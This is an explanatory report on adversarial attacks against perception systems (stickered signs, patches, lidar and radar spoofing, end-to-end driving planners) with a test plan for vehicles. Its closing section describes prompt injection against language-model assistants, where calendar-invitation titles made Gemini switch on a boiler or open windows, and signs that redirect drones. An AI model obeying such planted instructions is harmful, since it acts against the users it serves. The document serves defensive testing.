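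Combining surrogates with queries let attacks succeed with far fewer queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) computed each change on 20 surrogate models and used the target's replies to refine it. The attack changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. Its task was easier than that of the 2018 attack, which used 20,000 queries and had to produce a chosen label. In the 2022 test, any new top label counted as success, even a near-synonym. Still, the result shows that a limit on queries may not stop an attacker who has good surrogates.

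These figures apply to services that accept uploaded images and return scores. Someone attacking a car would have to print and mount a new pattern for each query, so a transfer attack is more realistic. A bank that accepts uploaded photographs is closer to the Google case, although it normally returns only a decision.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why models are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The cause matters to a buyer because it affects whether a second model from another supplier is likely to have the same weakness.

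Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Designers build networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train. As a result, many tiny changes to an image can add up, as in the worked example. On this view, the direction of a change matters more than the exact image, and changes in the same directions should fool different models that have learned the same task. The researchers tested this by showing a simple linear classifier the images that had fooled a neural network. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

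*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against this explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more joins in the gradient-sign direction than in random ones. The network is therefore not strictly linear from one image to the other, but it could still be roughly linear, since a line with many small bends can climb steadily. Carlini and Wagner measured the target answer's raw score along such paths and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

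In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the cause of adversarial examples lies in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows. Some features are useful but not robust. They help the model on ordinary images, but people do not perceive them and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change.

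To test the idea, the researchers altered training images so that a standard network misclassified each one, then relabelled each image with the class the network had assigned. For example, a picture of a dog, changed invisibly so that the network took it for a cat, was labelled "cat". To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. If the invisible changes had been meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

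On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the new network scored 63.3% when the researchers chose the false labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing. A little of this accuracy may come from visible features that the changes had slightly strengthened. In a stricter version, the researchers gave all images of one class the same false label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that relied on those features would score close to zero on normal images. This one scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful for classifying normal images from changes that people cannot see.

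This also explains why attacks transfer between models, since models trained on similar data will pick up similar fragile features. In the same study, transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled images.

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that fragile features explain every adversarial example, and newer work suggests that some have another cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained model. The researchers made both kinds and applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial examples still produced the attacker's chosen answer, compared with 3.9% of those designed not to transfer to other models. For 85.7% of the non-transferring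 examples, the model returned to the correct answer. Bugs were common when the permitted change to the image was very small, but attacks allowed larger changes mostly exploited features. The experiments used small images, and the researchers think there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

Crawford and colleagues repeated another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove the fragile features from the training images. A network trained normally on the cleaned images correctly classified only 2.0% of attacked images at a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They concluded that the cleaning had left many fragile features behind.

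A third explanation, given by Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one slightly activates others. On normal inputs, few features are active at once and the interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features that interfere with the one they want to change, and the effects add up inside the network by the same arithmetic as in the linear example.

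Their best evidence comes from toy models that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the models pack in more features generally made them easier to attack, and adversarial training made them pack in fewer. In ResNet-18, a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to measure packing indirectly. It is common for models to have more features than dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B has more than 128,000 vocabulary items but 4,096 dimensions.

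The explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack in, but still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question. The feature experiments are the most useful for a buyer because they suggest that two models trained on similar data will share many weaknesses. A second model added as a check may catch bugs specific to the first, but cannot be relied on to catch the weaknesses they share.

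### Why a computed pattern fails outside the computer

In a digital attack, the attacker sets every input value exactly, but printing the altered image and photographing it changes those values. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the obstacles to physical attacks in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Distance and angle alter the pattern's shape and detail in the camera image, and light and weather alter its colours. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register a very faint change at all. The attacker can also alter only the object, whereas many digital attacks alter the background too.

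In the linear example, the shift of 11.8 requires every change to have the same sign as its weight. If all weights are the same size and the camera's view scrambles the pattern so that only a fraction q of the signs still match, the shift becomes 11.8 × (2q − 1). This is about 1.2 when 55% of the signs match and zero when half match.

As *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts, Kurakin and colleagues first showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. But Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. Their conclusion held for patterns computed for a single fixed image.

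Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved the problem by including the changes of view in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for an altered image x′ that works on average across many random transformations t:

maximise E[log P(y* | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

E is the average over transformations drawn from a chosen distribution T, which might include rotation, scaling, brightness and camera noise. P(y* | t(x′)) is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen answer after the transformation. The distance d compares the altered and original images as the camera would record them. The program can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a new random sample of transformations and follows the average gradient. Details that help from only one viewpoint cancel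 out, leaving changes that work from most viewpoints.

For solid objects, the transformation includes rendering, the calculation of how a coloured surface looks from a given position. Athalye and colleagues tested the method in three settings, always with full knowledge of the target, Inception v3, and with randomly chosen wrong answers:

| Test | Views of each | Chosen wrong answer | Correct answer |
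|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 1,000 | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 solid objects, simulated | 100 | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle, as "rifle" | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball, as "espresso" | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

In the remaining cases, the classifier gave some other answer. The success rate fell as the task became more realistic, and only two physical objects were tested. Making an example robust to more kinds of view generally required a larger and more visible change.

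An object that fools the classifier in 82% of photographs may still fail from every viewpoint in one narrow range. If a car passes through that range while it still has time to brake, the attack fails, however high its average success rate. An attacker who knows this can weight the transformations towards the views a car has while it can still brake, and a tester should do the same.

### Patches that need no disguise

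Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up the requirement that the change be small. Their attacker may change one area of the image as much as they like but must leave the rest alone. The result is a printed patch that works in scenes the attacker has never seen:

maximise E[log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operation A applies transformation t to patch p and places it in image x at location l. The average now covers images and locations as well as transformations, so the attacker does not need to know where the patch will end up or what will be next to it.

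The researchers used five ImageNet classifiers. In the white-box tests, they computed and tested the patch on the same models. In the black-box test, they computed it on four models and tested it on the fifth. They pasted each patch into 400 test images at random places and in a range of sizes, and used an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control. The computed "toaster" patches were far more effective than the ordinary picture at the same size. In a physical demonstration, a classifier was 97% confident that a photograph of a banana on a table showed a banana. With a printed patch beside the banana, it was 99% confident that the photograph showed a toaster.

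When Brown and colleagues tried the patch on a third-party recognition app, it transferred less well and had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted the colours for printing, which may be one reason.

They suggest that the attack works because a classifier must give one answer for the whole image, so a striking enough object can determine that answer. A detector labels each object separately, so it should be harder to mislead. They expected it to label the patch as a toaster and still recognise the banana. In a car, that would be an appearing attack rather than a hiding attack.

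Anyone with a printer can also attack using a patch that someone else has computed and shared. A passer-by may mistake the patch for art or advertising, and in many systems no person checks the images. A defence tested only against faint changes to every pixel may give no protection against patches.

### The stickered stop sign

The best-known physical experiment, by Eykholt and colleagues, made classifiers read a stop sign as a speed limit. Like Athalye and colleagues, the researchers averaged over many views, but they combined simulated changes with real photographs of signs, since a simulation may leave out some physical effects. They minimised:

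λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)]

The mask M confines the change δ to chosen parts of the sign, so the result can look like graffiti. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. NPS, which other researchers had devised for adversarial glasses, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The last term is the average loss over many views xᵢ, where f is the classifier and Tᵢ bends the pattern to fit each view.

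The team trained two classifiers. One recognised 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. The other, trained on German signs with American stop signs substituted, reached 95.7%. In the laboratory test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier read a clean sign correctly from the same position. In the road test, they drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a phone and classified every tenth frame.

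| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These success rates measure how often the classifier gave one particular wrong answer, a speed limit of 45 for the American classifier and 80 for the German one. With only 15 positions, each one changes the rate by almost seven percentage points. Some successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the American classifier gave the sign with black and white stickers a score of 0.37 for the speed limit and 0.31 for a stop sign.

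The experiment showed that physical stickers can work across a wide range of views, but it did not show that they would make a car run a stop sign. The researchers had full knowledge of the classifiers and cropped the sign out of each image by hand, a job that a detector does in a car. When they cropped less precisely, the targeted success rate averaged 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted the attack to a detector, but an attack that fools the detector must also get past the tracker and planner, where the printed signs tested by Wang and colleagues failed.

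These experiments established that physical attacks are possible, but they tested models that are now eight or more years old. Their success rates cannot be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed against a current car or face matcher.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The basic computation has changed little. Crawford and colleagues still used projected gradient descent, with 100 steps, to produce the ordinary adversarial examples in their 2026 study. The larger change is that newer methods steer an image generator, which produces pictures from a written description, towards pictures that fool the target. Older methods adjust pixels freely and often produce a strange-looking pattern that fits one surrogate model too closely.

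*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to road signs. It describes an appearing attack, in which a recognition model classifies patterns as real signs although they are meant to look harmless to people. Earlier attempts with image generators had been fairly ineffective and worked poorly on unfamiliar types of sign. Ma and colleagues guided the generator with a loss based on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, and added controls over the pattern's position and style. In physical tests across different distances, angles, lighting conditions and types of sign, the average attack success rate was 83.3%. Ma and colleagues attribute this rate largely to good transfer between models.

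That figure is close to the 84.8% from the 2017 road test, but the task was harder because the patterns had to work on models other than the one used to make them. The figure measures only sign recognition, not whether a car brakes or changes speed.

Image generators also weaken visual inspection, because an inspector who looks for noisy, garish patches may miss a pattern that looks like an ordinary sticker or poster. Random crops and colour changes offer some defence. In work by Crawford and colleagues, they undid most of the attacks that relied on one model's quirks, but left 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples working. Attacks that still work through a camera and transfer between models probably belong mostly to the second group, so a tester should include them even when a system already alters its images at random.

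## Testing road vehicles against altered signs, lanes and sensor signals

A pattern that fools a detector through a camera may not change how the vehicle drives. To test the whole vehicle, a tester has to follow the error from the sensor through the detector, tracker and planner to the brakes and steering. In an open-loop test, the tester plays recorded images into the system and scores its outputs. In a closed-loop test, those outputs control the car, on a track or in a simulator, so each decision changes what the sensors pick up next. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but they cannot show whether a car recovers from an error or whether small errors add up.

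### Thirty hiding attacks on four production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, published in 2025, reported the first large test of altered signs on cars sold to the public. Its six researchers include all five who ran the 2023 braking simulations. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling US brands. To keep the makers anonymous, they listed five models, one of them a decoy.

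One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave the team five functions to attack. They tried three published hiding attacks on each function, including an adaptation of the well-known stickered stop sign. They computed every attack on two surrogate detectors, giving 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. The inventors of the attacks had not released their code, so the team rebuilt it by reading their papers and asking them questions.

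The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. The published rates also predicted poorly which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes. Both successful attacks worked in all three runs, against the stop-sign function of the car that recognised both stop and speed-limit signs. No attack worked against that car's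 speed-limit function.

The figure of 6.67% is a share of combinations, not the chance that a sticker will fool a car. An attacker who finds a combination that works will use it again, so for owners of the vulnerable model the relevant result is three successes out of three. But three runs are very few, and an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail all three about 5% of the time. The researchers also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of the five listed brands, as if every model of a brand used the same system.

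### Why a single detection can defeat a hiding attack

The researchers propose that the main cause is sign memory, which they call spatial memorisation. To test for it, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four models still acted on the missing sign every time. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

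A hiding attack then has to work every time and an appearing attack only once. Suppose there are 20 moments when the car could store the sign, and the result at each is independent of the others:

- A hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%.
- An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

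Treating the results as independent is a simplification, because successive camera frames look much alike and an attack that works in one will tend to work in the next. If the results at all 20 moments were always the same, the hiding attack would succeed 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%. Real rates should usually lie between these figures and the ones calculated assuming independence.

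The study turns the idea into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/nvt)

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/nvt)

Here d is the distance from which the system can detect a normal sign. The tester divides it into n equal stretches and measures fᵢ, the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest time in which the system can store a sign. The car therefore has d/vt chances to store the sign on the whole approach, or d/nvt in each stretch. The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the terms for all n stretches.

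The researchers printed the three hiding attacks, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and calculated both kinds of rate for research detectors:

| Hiding attack on a stop sign | Average over frames | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted stop-sign stickers, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 attack, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 attack, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other models | 39.1% | 12.6% |

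A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over just one range of distances. The 2022 attack worked in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres of the sign but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where the system would almost certainly detect and store the sign. The 2019 method also has an appearing version, which scored 87.6% on SysAA in the white-box test and 64.2% after transfer.

These calculated rates depend heavily on t, the time the system needs to store a sign, which the researchers knew only to be no more than a second. If a car approaches from 30 metres at 30 mph and the attack works in 90% of frames throughout, SysHA is 79% when t is 1 second but 9% when t is 0.1 seconds. The study averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, so its SysHA figures are rough.

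Speed matters for the same reason. A system that needs half a second to store a sign and can detect it from 50 metres gets about 45 chances at 5 mph, so the same 90% attack succeeds on about 1% of approaches. At 30 mph the system gets only seven or eight chances, and the attack succeeds on about 46%. The rooftop tests may therefore have made the cars look safer against hiding attacks than they would be on a road.

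Sign memory also cannot explain the differences between the four cars, because the vulnerable car had it and the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. Much of the low success rate may be due to the attacks transferring poorly to unfamiliar detectors. The researchers could not separate this effect from that of memory because they had no access to the cars' internal detections, and they call memory only a potential major factor.

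A later test on production cars fits the other half of the prediction, that appearing attacks should be easier. Ma and colleagues used their image-generator method to make one car display a 5 km/h speed limit and another a "Children Crossing" sign. They drove each car past the pattern ten times per scenario, moved the car away between runs to clear its memory, and watched the dashboard. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs. They showed the more dangerous result, an unnecessary stop for a false stop sign, only in a simulator, where the car stopped in all ten runs. Older appearing attacks never stopped it because the detector recognised the false sign too late.

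Both studies relied on the dashboard, a convenient but imperfect measure. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the lane-keeping display with other signals during 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 production models. They estimate that the display showed the lane as "not detected" in only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive. They had no direct record of what the cars perceived and inferred it from three imperfect signals, so the 47% is uncertain. Still, a tester should record the car's speed, position and internal messages as well as its display.

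### Lane markings and projected images

Lane-keeping systems find the lane lines in a camera image and steer between them. Researchers have misled these systems with patches on the road, shadows and projected lines. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, point out that objects on the road are easy to notice and remove, projections need darkness, and shadows need the sun in the right place.

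Their own attack works from the roadside and targets newer systems that use several cameras to map lanes, crossings and road edges as the car drives. They found that two such models tend to draw asymmetrical roads as symmetrical. Without any attack, one model made this error in about a third of 100 scenes where only one edge turned away, as at a fork, and the other made it in 60. An attacker can trigger the same error with a flashlight or a printed patch beside the road, so that an exit disappears from the map.

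On recorded drives, the attacks made up to 44% of the targeted routes unreachable and led to planned paths that hit the real road edge in up to 27% of cases. Lou and colleagues also produced false maps at five places with a real test vehicle, but the collisions were calculated from recorded data. The attack works only in suitable places. On a symmetrical stretch of road, the flashlight did not change the predicted shape.

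Projected images can fool camera-based systems because cameras judge depth poorly. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes earlier work in which driver-assistance systems treated flat projections of pedestrians and road signs as real objects. It adds that sharper cameras can make the problem worse because they capture the false image in more detail. A system that also measures depth, for example with lidar, can check whether an apparent pedestrian is flat.

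Recent tests of such images provide little evidence about full-size cars at road speed. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) projected false lane lines onto the track of a small self-driving vehicle. *PHANTOM* (2025) used images that look solid from one viewpoint, and tested them in a simulator at 20 to 50 mph. Their effect peaked only when the car was within 6 to 8 metres. A car at 50 mph covers 8 metres in 0.36 seconds, so it would pass the image before it could slow down much. At 20 mph, a hard stop takes about 7 metres, and the car could brake sharply for an object that isn't there.

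### Lasers and mirrors against lidar

A lidar measures distance by timing the echoes of its laser pulses. An attacker can overwrite the real echoes with stronger laser light. The attacker must synchronize the false pulses with the lidar's scan to make an object appear. Hiding an object takes less knowledge of the scan, because the attacker can flood the sensor with rapid pulses that replace the points on the object with scattered noise.

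Before 2025, researchers had shown lidar spoofing only in laboratories or against vehicles moving at up to 5 km/h. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), built a roadside device that tracks a moving lidar. On a private road, they aimed it at a car approaching from 110 metres away at up to 60 km/h and tried to hide a pedestrian standing near the device. They tested two recent lidars, one of which uses pulse fingerprinting to check whether a returning pulse matches the timing of the pulses it sent out.

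The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, with the attack figures measured at 60 km/h:

| Distance to pedestrian | No fingerprinting: clean | No fingerprinting: attack | Fingerprinting: clean | Fingerprinting: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
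| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise the row for 20 to 30 metres because they give the braking distance from 60 km/h as 20 metres. That figure excludes the distance the car travels before the system reacts. A delay of half a second adds about 8 metres, so the car would have to detect the pedestrian from about 28 metres away. Without fingerprinting, the attack worked almost every time at that range.

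For the lidar with fingerprinting, the reported attack success rate of 50% between 20 and 30 metres is weak evidence that the attack worked, because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The attack had a clear effect only at longer distances. A supplier who quoted only the 50% could make the lidar look half protected at 20 to 30 metres, when the detector already performed badly there.

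These rates describe the detector's output in a car that was not controlled by driving software. The team also ran closed-loop tests on a small vehicle driven by Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under the attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, the attack made the vehicle stop for a wall that did not exist. That test used an older lidar with a predictable scan. Random pulse timing, which is common in newer models, defeats this form of the attack.

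The study shows that the laser can hide a pedestrian from a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h and that a hidden object can cause a crash, but it showed these in different vehicles at very different speeds. The vehicle that crashed also relied on lidar to detect objects. A robotaxi that combines lidar with cameras and radar might still detect the obstacle, although Sato and colleagues warn that current Level 4 vehicles depend heavily on lidar. They also describe their equipment as costly.

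Mirrors are a much cheaper way to deceive a lidar. When a pulse bounces off a mirror and returns from a real object elsewhere, the lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. It therefore records an object behind the mirror that isn't there.

*MirrorGuard* (2026) traced the error through the whole driving system in closed-loop tests. The detector labelled the phantom a car, and the tracker assigned it a near-certain probability of existing. As the vehicle approached, the visible part of the phantom shrank, the detector's score fell and the tracker deleted it, but by then the vehicle was already braking. A test that monitored only the attacked vehicle would have recorded a safe stop, but when the researchers added a following car that took 1.75 seconds to react, it hit the test vehicle from behind in every attack run. With their defence switched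 on, the vehicle never stopped for the phantom and the following car never hit it.

### Radio interference with radar and lidar

Automotive radar measures distance and speed by comparing the radio signal it sends with the echo. An attacker can jam it by transmitting enough power on the same band to mask the echoes. A spoofing attack instead imitates an echo, so that the radar reports an obstacle that is not there or the wrong distance to a real one.

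According to the survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), researchers experimenting with a Tesla Model S have made the radar detect false obstacles or miss real ones. Others tested five spoofing scenarios on a Lincoln MKZ automated vehicle, including emergency braking, lane changes and interference with cruise control. These experiments show that spoofing can work on real vehicles, but they do not give a failure rate for a current car, since cars differ in how much they rely on radar and some don't use it.

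Radio signals can also disturb lidar, although it senses with laser light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found that electromagnetic interference can affect a lidar's receiving circuit, its internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer its beam, even in lidars that had passed strict tests of electromagnetic compatibility. Those tests check for accidental interference, so passing them is weak evidence that a lidar can resist an attacker who chooses the signal.

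### What 2026 tests of end-to-end driving systems found

An end-to-end system has no separate detector or tracker to examine, so a tester has to start with the path the system chooses. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied four recent planners of this type. Each uses a neural network to score a fixed list of up to 16,384 possible paths against the camera images. The car takes the path with the highest score, without a separate safety check. Scores are often close, so a small change to an image can give an unsafe path the highest score.

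The researchers had full knowledge of the planners and changed the front camera's image by at most 8 brightness levels. By their own definition, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on all four planners, but the share of scenarios with an at-fault collision ranged from 25.8% to 50.7%. The success rate was therefore about two to four times the collision rate. An attacker would also need access to the camera's data channel. A patch on another vehicle would not require that access, but the researchers only simulated such patches.

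*UniAda* (2026) looked for a single faint change that would disturb steering and acceleration across many images. On three end-to-end driving systems, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the best earlier method did. A tester cannot tell from an error in degrees whether the car left its lane, because the system may correct itself in the next frame.

Closed-loop tests can answer that question. *AD²* (2026) interfered with the cameras of complete end-to-end systems in simulated traffic, either continuously or at intervals, and counted traffic infractions. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) simulated patches against driving systems that combine vision with a language model. The patches were meant to hide a pedestrian at a crossing in one scenario and to alter steering on a highway in the other. Such systems may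 also mistake the words on a road sign for an instruction.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that counting collisions can miss an attack. In its simulations, an attacker drove ahead of the target car with a screen on the back of the attacking car and changed the picture according to how the target responded. The target kept obeying traffic rules but gradually left its route, and on 34 of 39 routes it ended up at the attacker's chosen destination. The attack worked on two driving systems, although the physical test used only a small model car. A robotaxi might detect from its navigation that it had left the planned route, so testers should check whether it does and how soon it reacts.

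All these results come from simulators, recorded scenes or a model car. They show that end-to-end training does not remove the weakness, but they cannot show how often a production vehicle would fail or whether end-to-end systems are safer than those with separate modules.

### A test plan with failure criteria

The tester should first choose attacks from the vehicle's threat model, including at least one hiding attack, one appearing attack and one attack on each type of sensor the car relies on. Every attack needs two controls, an unaltered scene and a scene with a similar but harmless addition, such as a sticker of the same size showing an ordinary picture. Without the second control, the tester cannot separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of covering part of the sign.

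The tester should then record the result at each stage:

| Stage | What to measure | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Missed and false objects at each distance, compared with the controls | More errors than in the controls at any distance where the car must decide; investigate the later stages |
| Stored objects | What the system has on record at the last point where the car can brake in time | A real sign or obstacle is missing, or a false one stays long enough to affect the plan |
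| Planned path | Speed, path and destination | The plan leaves out a necessary stop, adds a needless one, crosses the road edge or leaves the route |
| Vehicle | Position, speed, braking and distance to the car behind | The car crosses the stop line, hits a dummy, leaves its lane, or brakes hard or stops without a real cause |
| Recovery | Warnings, and behaviour during and after the attack | The driver gets no warning in time to act, or a driverless car carries on at full speed with a sensor it cannot rely on |

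A system that fails at the vehicle stage fails the whole test, regardless of its results at earlier stages. If only the detector fails, the system can still pass, but the car's safety then depends on its memory, planner or other sensors, so the tester should attack those next. For an end-to-end system, testing starts with the planned path. With a sealed production car, the tester may be able to observe only the last two stages and should ask the maker for logs of the others.

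At 30 mph, the car must have detected and stored a stop sign by 15 to 26 metres before the line, depending on how hard it brakes, plus the distance it travels while the system reacts. Tests should cover the speeds at which the car will meet the sign in normal driving. A slow approach gives the car more chances to register any sign, so it can make attacks that hide a real sign look weaker and appearing attacks, which create a false one, look stronger. If a fast test would endanger people, the tester can run the car's own software in a simulator and use slow track tests to check that the simulator is realistic.

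A test needs many runs to show that failures are rare. If a car passes 59 independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate under those conditions is below 5%. Between runs, the tester must clear any signs the car has stored by moving it well away, as Ma and colleagues did. After a software update that changes the detector, tracker or planner, the tester should repeat at least the attacks that came closest to causing a failure.

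## Testing robots, drones and buildings controlled by language models

A sticker on a stop sign can mislead a detector about what is in front of it. Prompt injection can go further by giving a language model instructions. If the model controls a robot, a drone or a building, an attacker may be able to move machinery this way.

### Why content can become a command

A language model receives its instructions and any outside material as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into lists of numbers. A vision-language model also accepts images. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, a study of signs that redirect drones and vehicles, describe its output y in a form equivalent to:

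y = L(V(I), T(p))

V converts the image I and T converts the written prompt p into the same numerical space. The language model L processes both together, so words on a wall in the image reach the same part of the model as the designer's instructions.

Ordinary software can avoid this problem by sending commands and data separately. If someone types a command into the name field of a well-built database program, the database just stores it as a name. A language model has no separate channel for commands. Developers can mark outside text as data and train the model to disregard orders in it, but the model learns only a tendency to do so. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), which concerns robots that plan with language models, attributes indirect prompt injection to this inability to reliably tell data from instructions. The injection is "indirect" because the attacker plants the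 text in something the system will read, and the user is the victim.

Text planted by an attacker can control equipment when other software carries out the language model's output. For example, a model that runs an office block might check the weather on a web page that contains an order to switch off the heating. The model may then send the heating controller the same command it would send at the building manager's request, and the controller cannot distinguish between the two.

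### Calendar invitations that operated a home

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested assistants based on Google's Gemini, which can read a user's calendar and email and operate home devices. The researchers sent calendar invitations with instructions in the title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title and treated it as a command. After the user's next routine reply, it switched on a boiler, opened the windows or turned on the lights.

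Google had built some separation into the system. An orchestrator model plans the work and passes tasks to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. The agents do not share their working material, and only the orchestrator may start another agent. But the calendar agent has to report the events it finds, so the planted title reached the orchestrator in an ordinary report.

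The study demonstrates 14 attack scenarios, including deleting appointments and streaming video of the user through Zoom. The researchers recorded videos of the attacks working on their own accounts, but they give no success rates. The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar had to accept the invitation. Attacks on the home also required the victim to have linked devices to the assistant.

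Nassi and colleagues told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and classifiers to detect planted instructions. It reran the original attacks and many variations to check the fixes. The researchers then estimated the risk remaining under a similar set of defences and lowered the risk rating for opening the windows from critical to medium.

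That estimate is an average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for how easy an attack is. It is based on the assumption that an attacker would now need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and months of preparation. The average is 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack is rated "moderately likely" instead of "unlikely". One more point on any of the six scores would have put the window attack back at high risk.

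In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed that instructions hidden in an invitation's description field could still make Google Gemini leak private meeting data (SiliconANGLE, *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data*, 2026). Google used a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but Dataconomy (2026) reports that it missed these because they looked innocuous. Android Authority reports that Google has since added protections against this attack too. Miggo's attack did not operate anything in a home, so it did not test the confirmation step for devices.

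### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

Burbano and colleagues put the instructions on signs that people can read. They used a language model to suggest short phrases, tested them on the target model, and then searched for the most effective combination of words and colours. The attacker could query the target beforehand and knew its standing instructions, but had no access to its internals.

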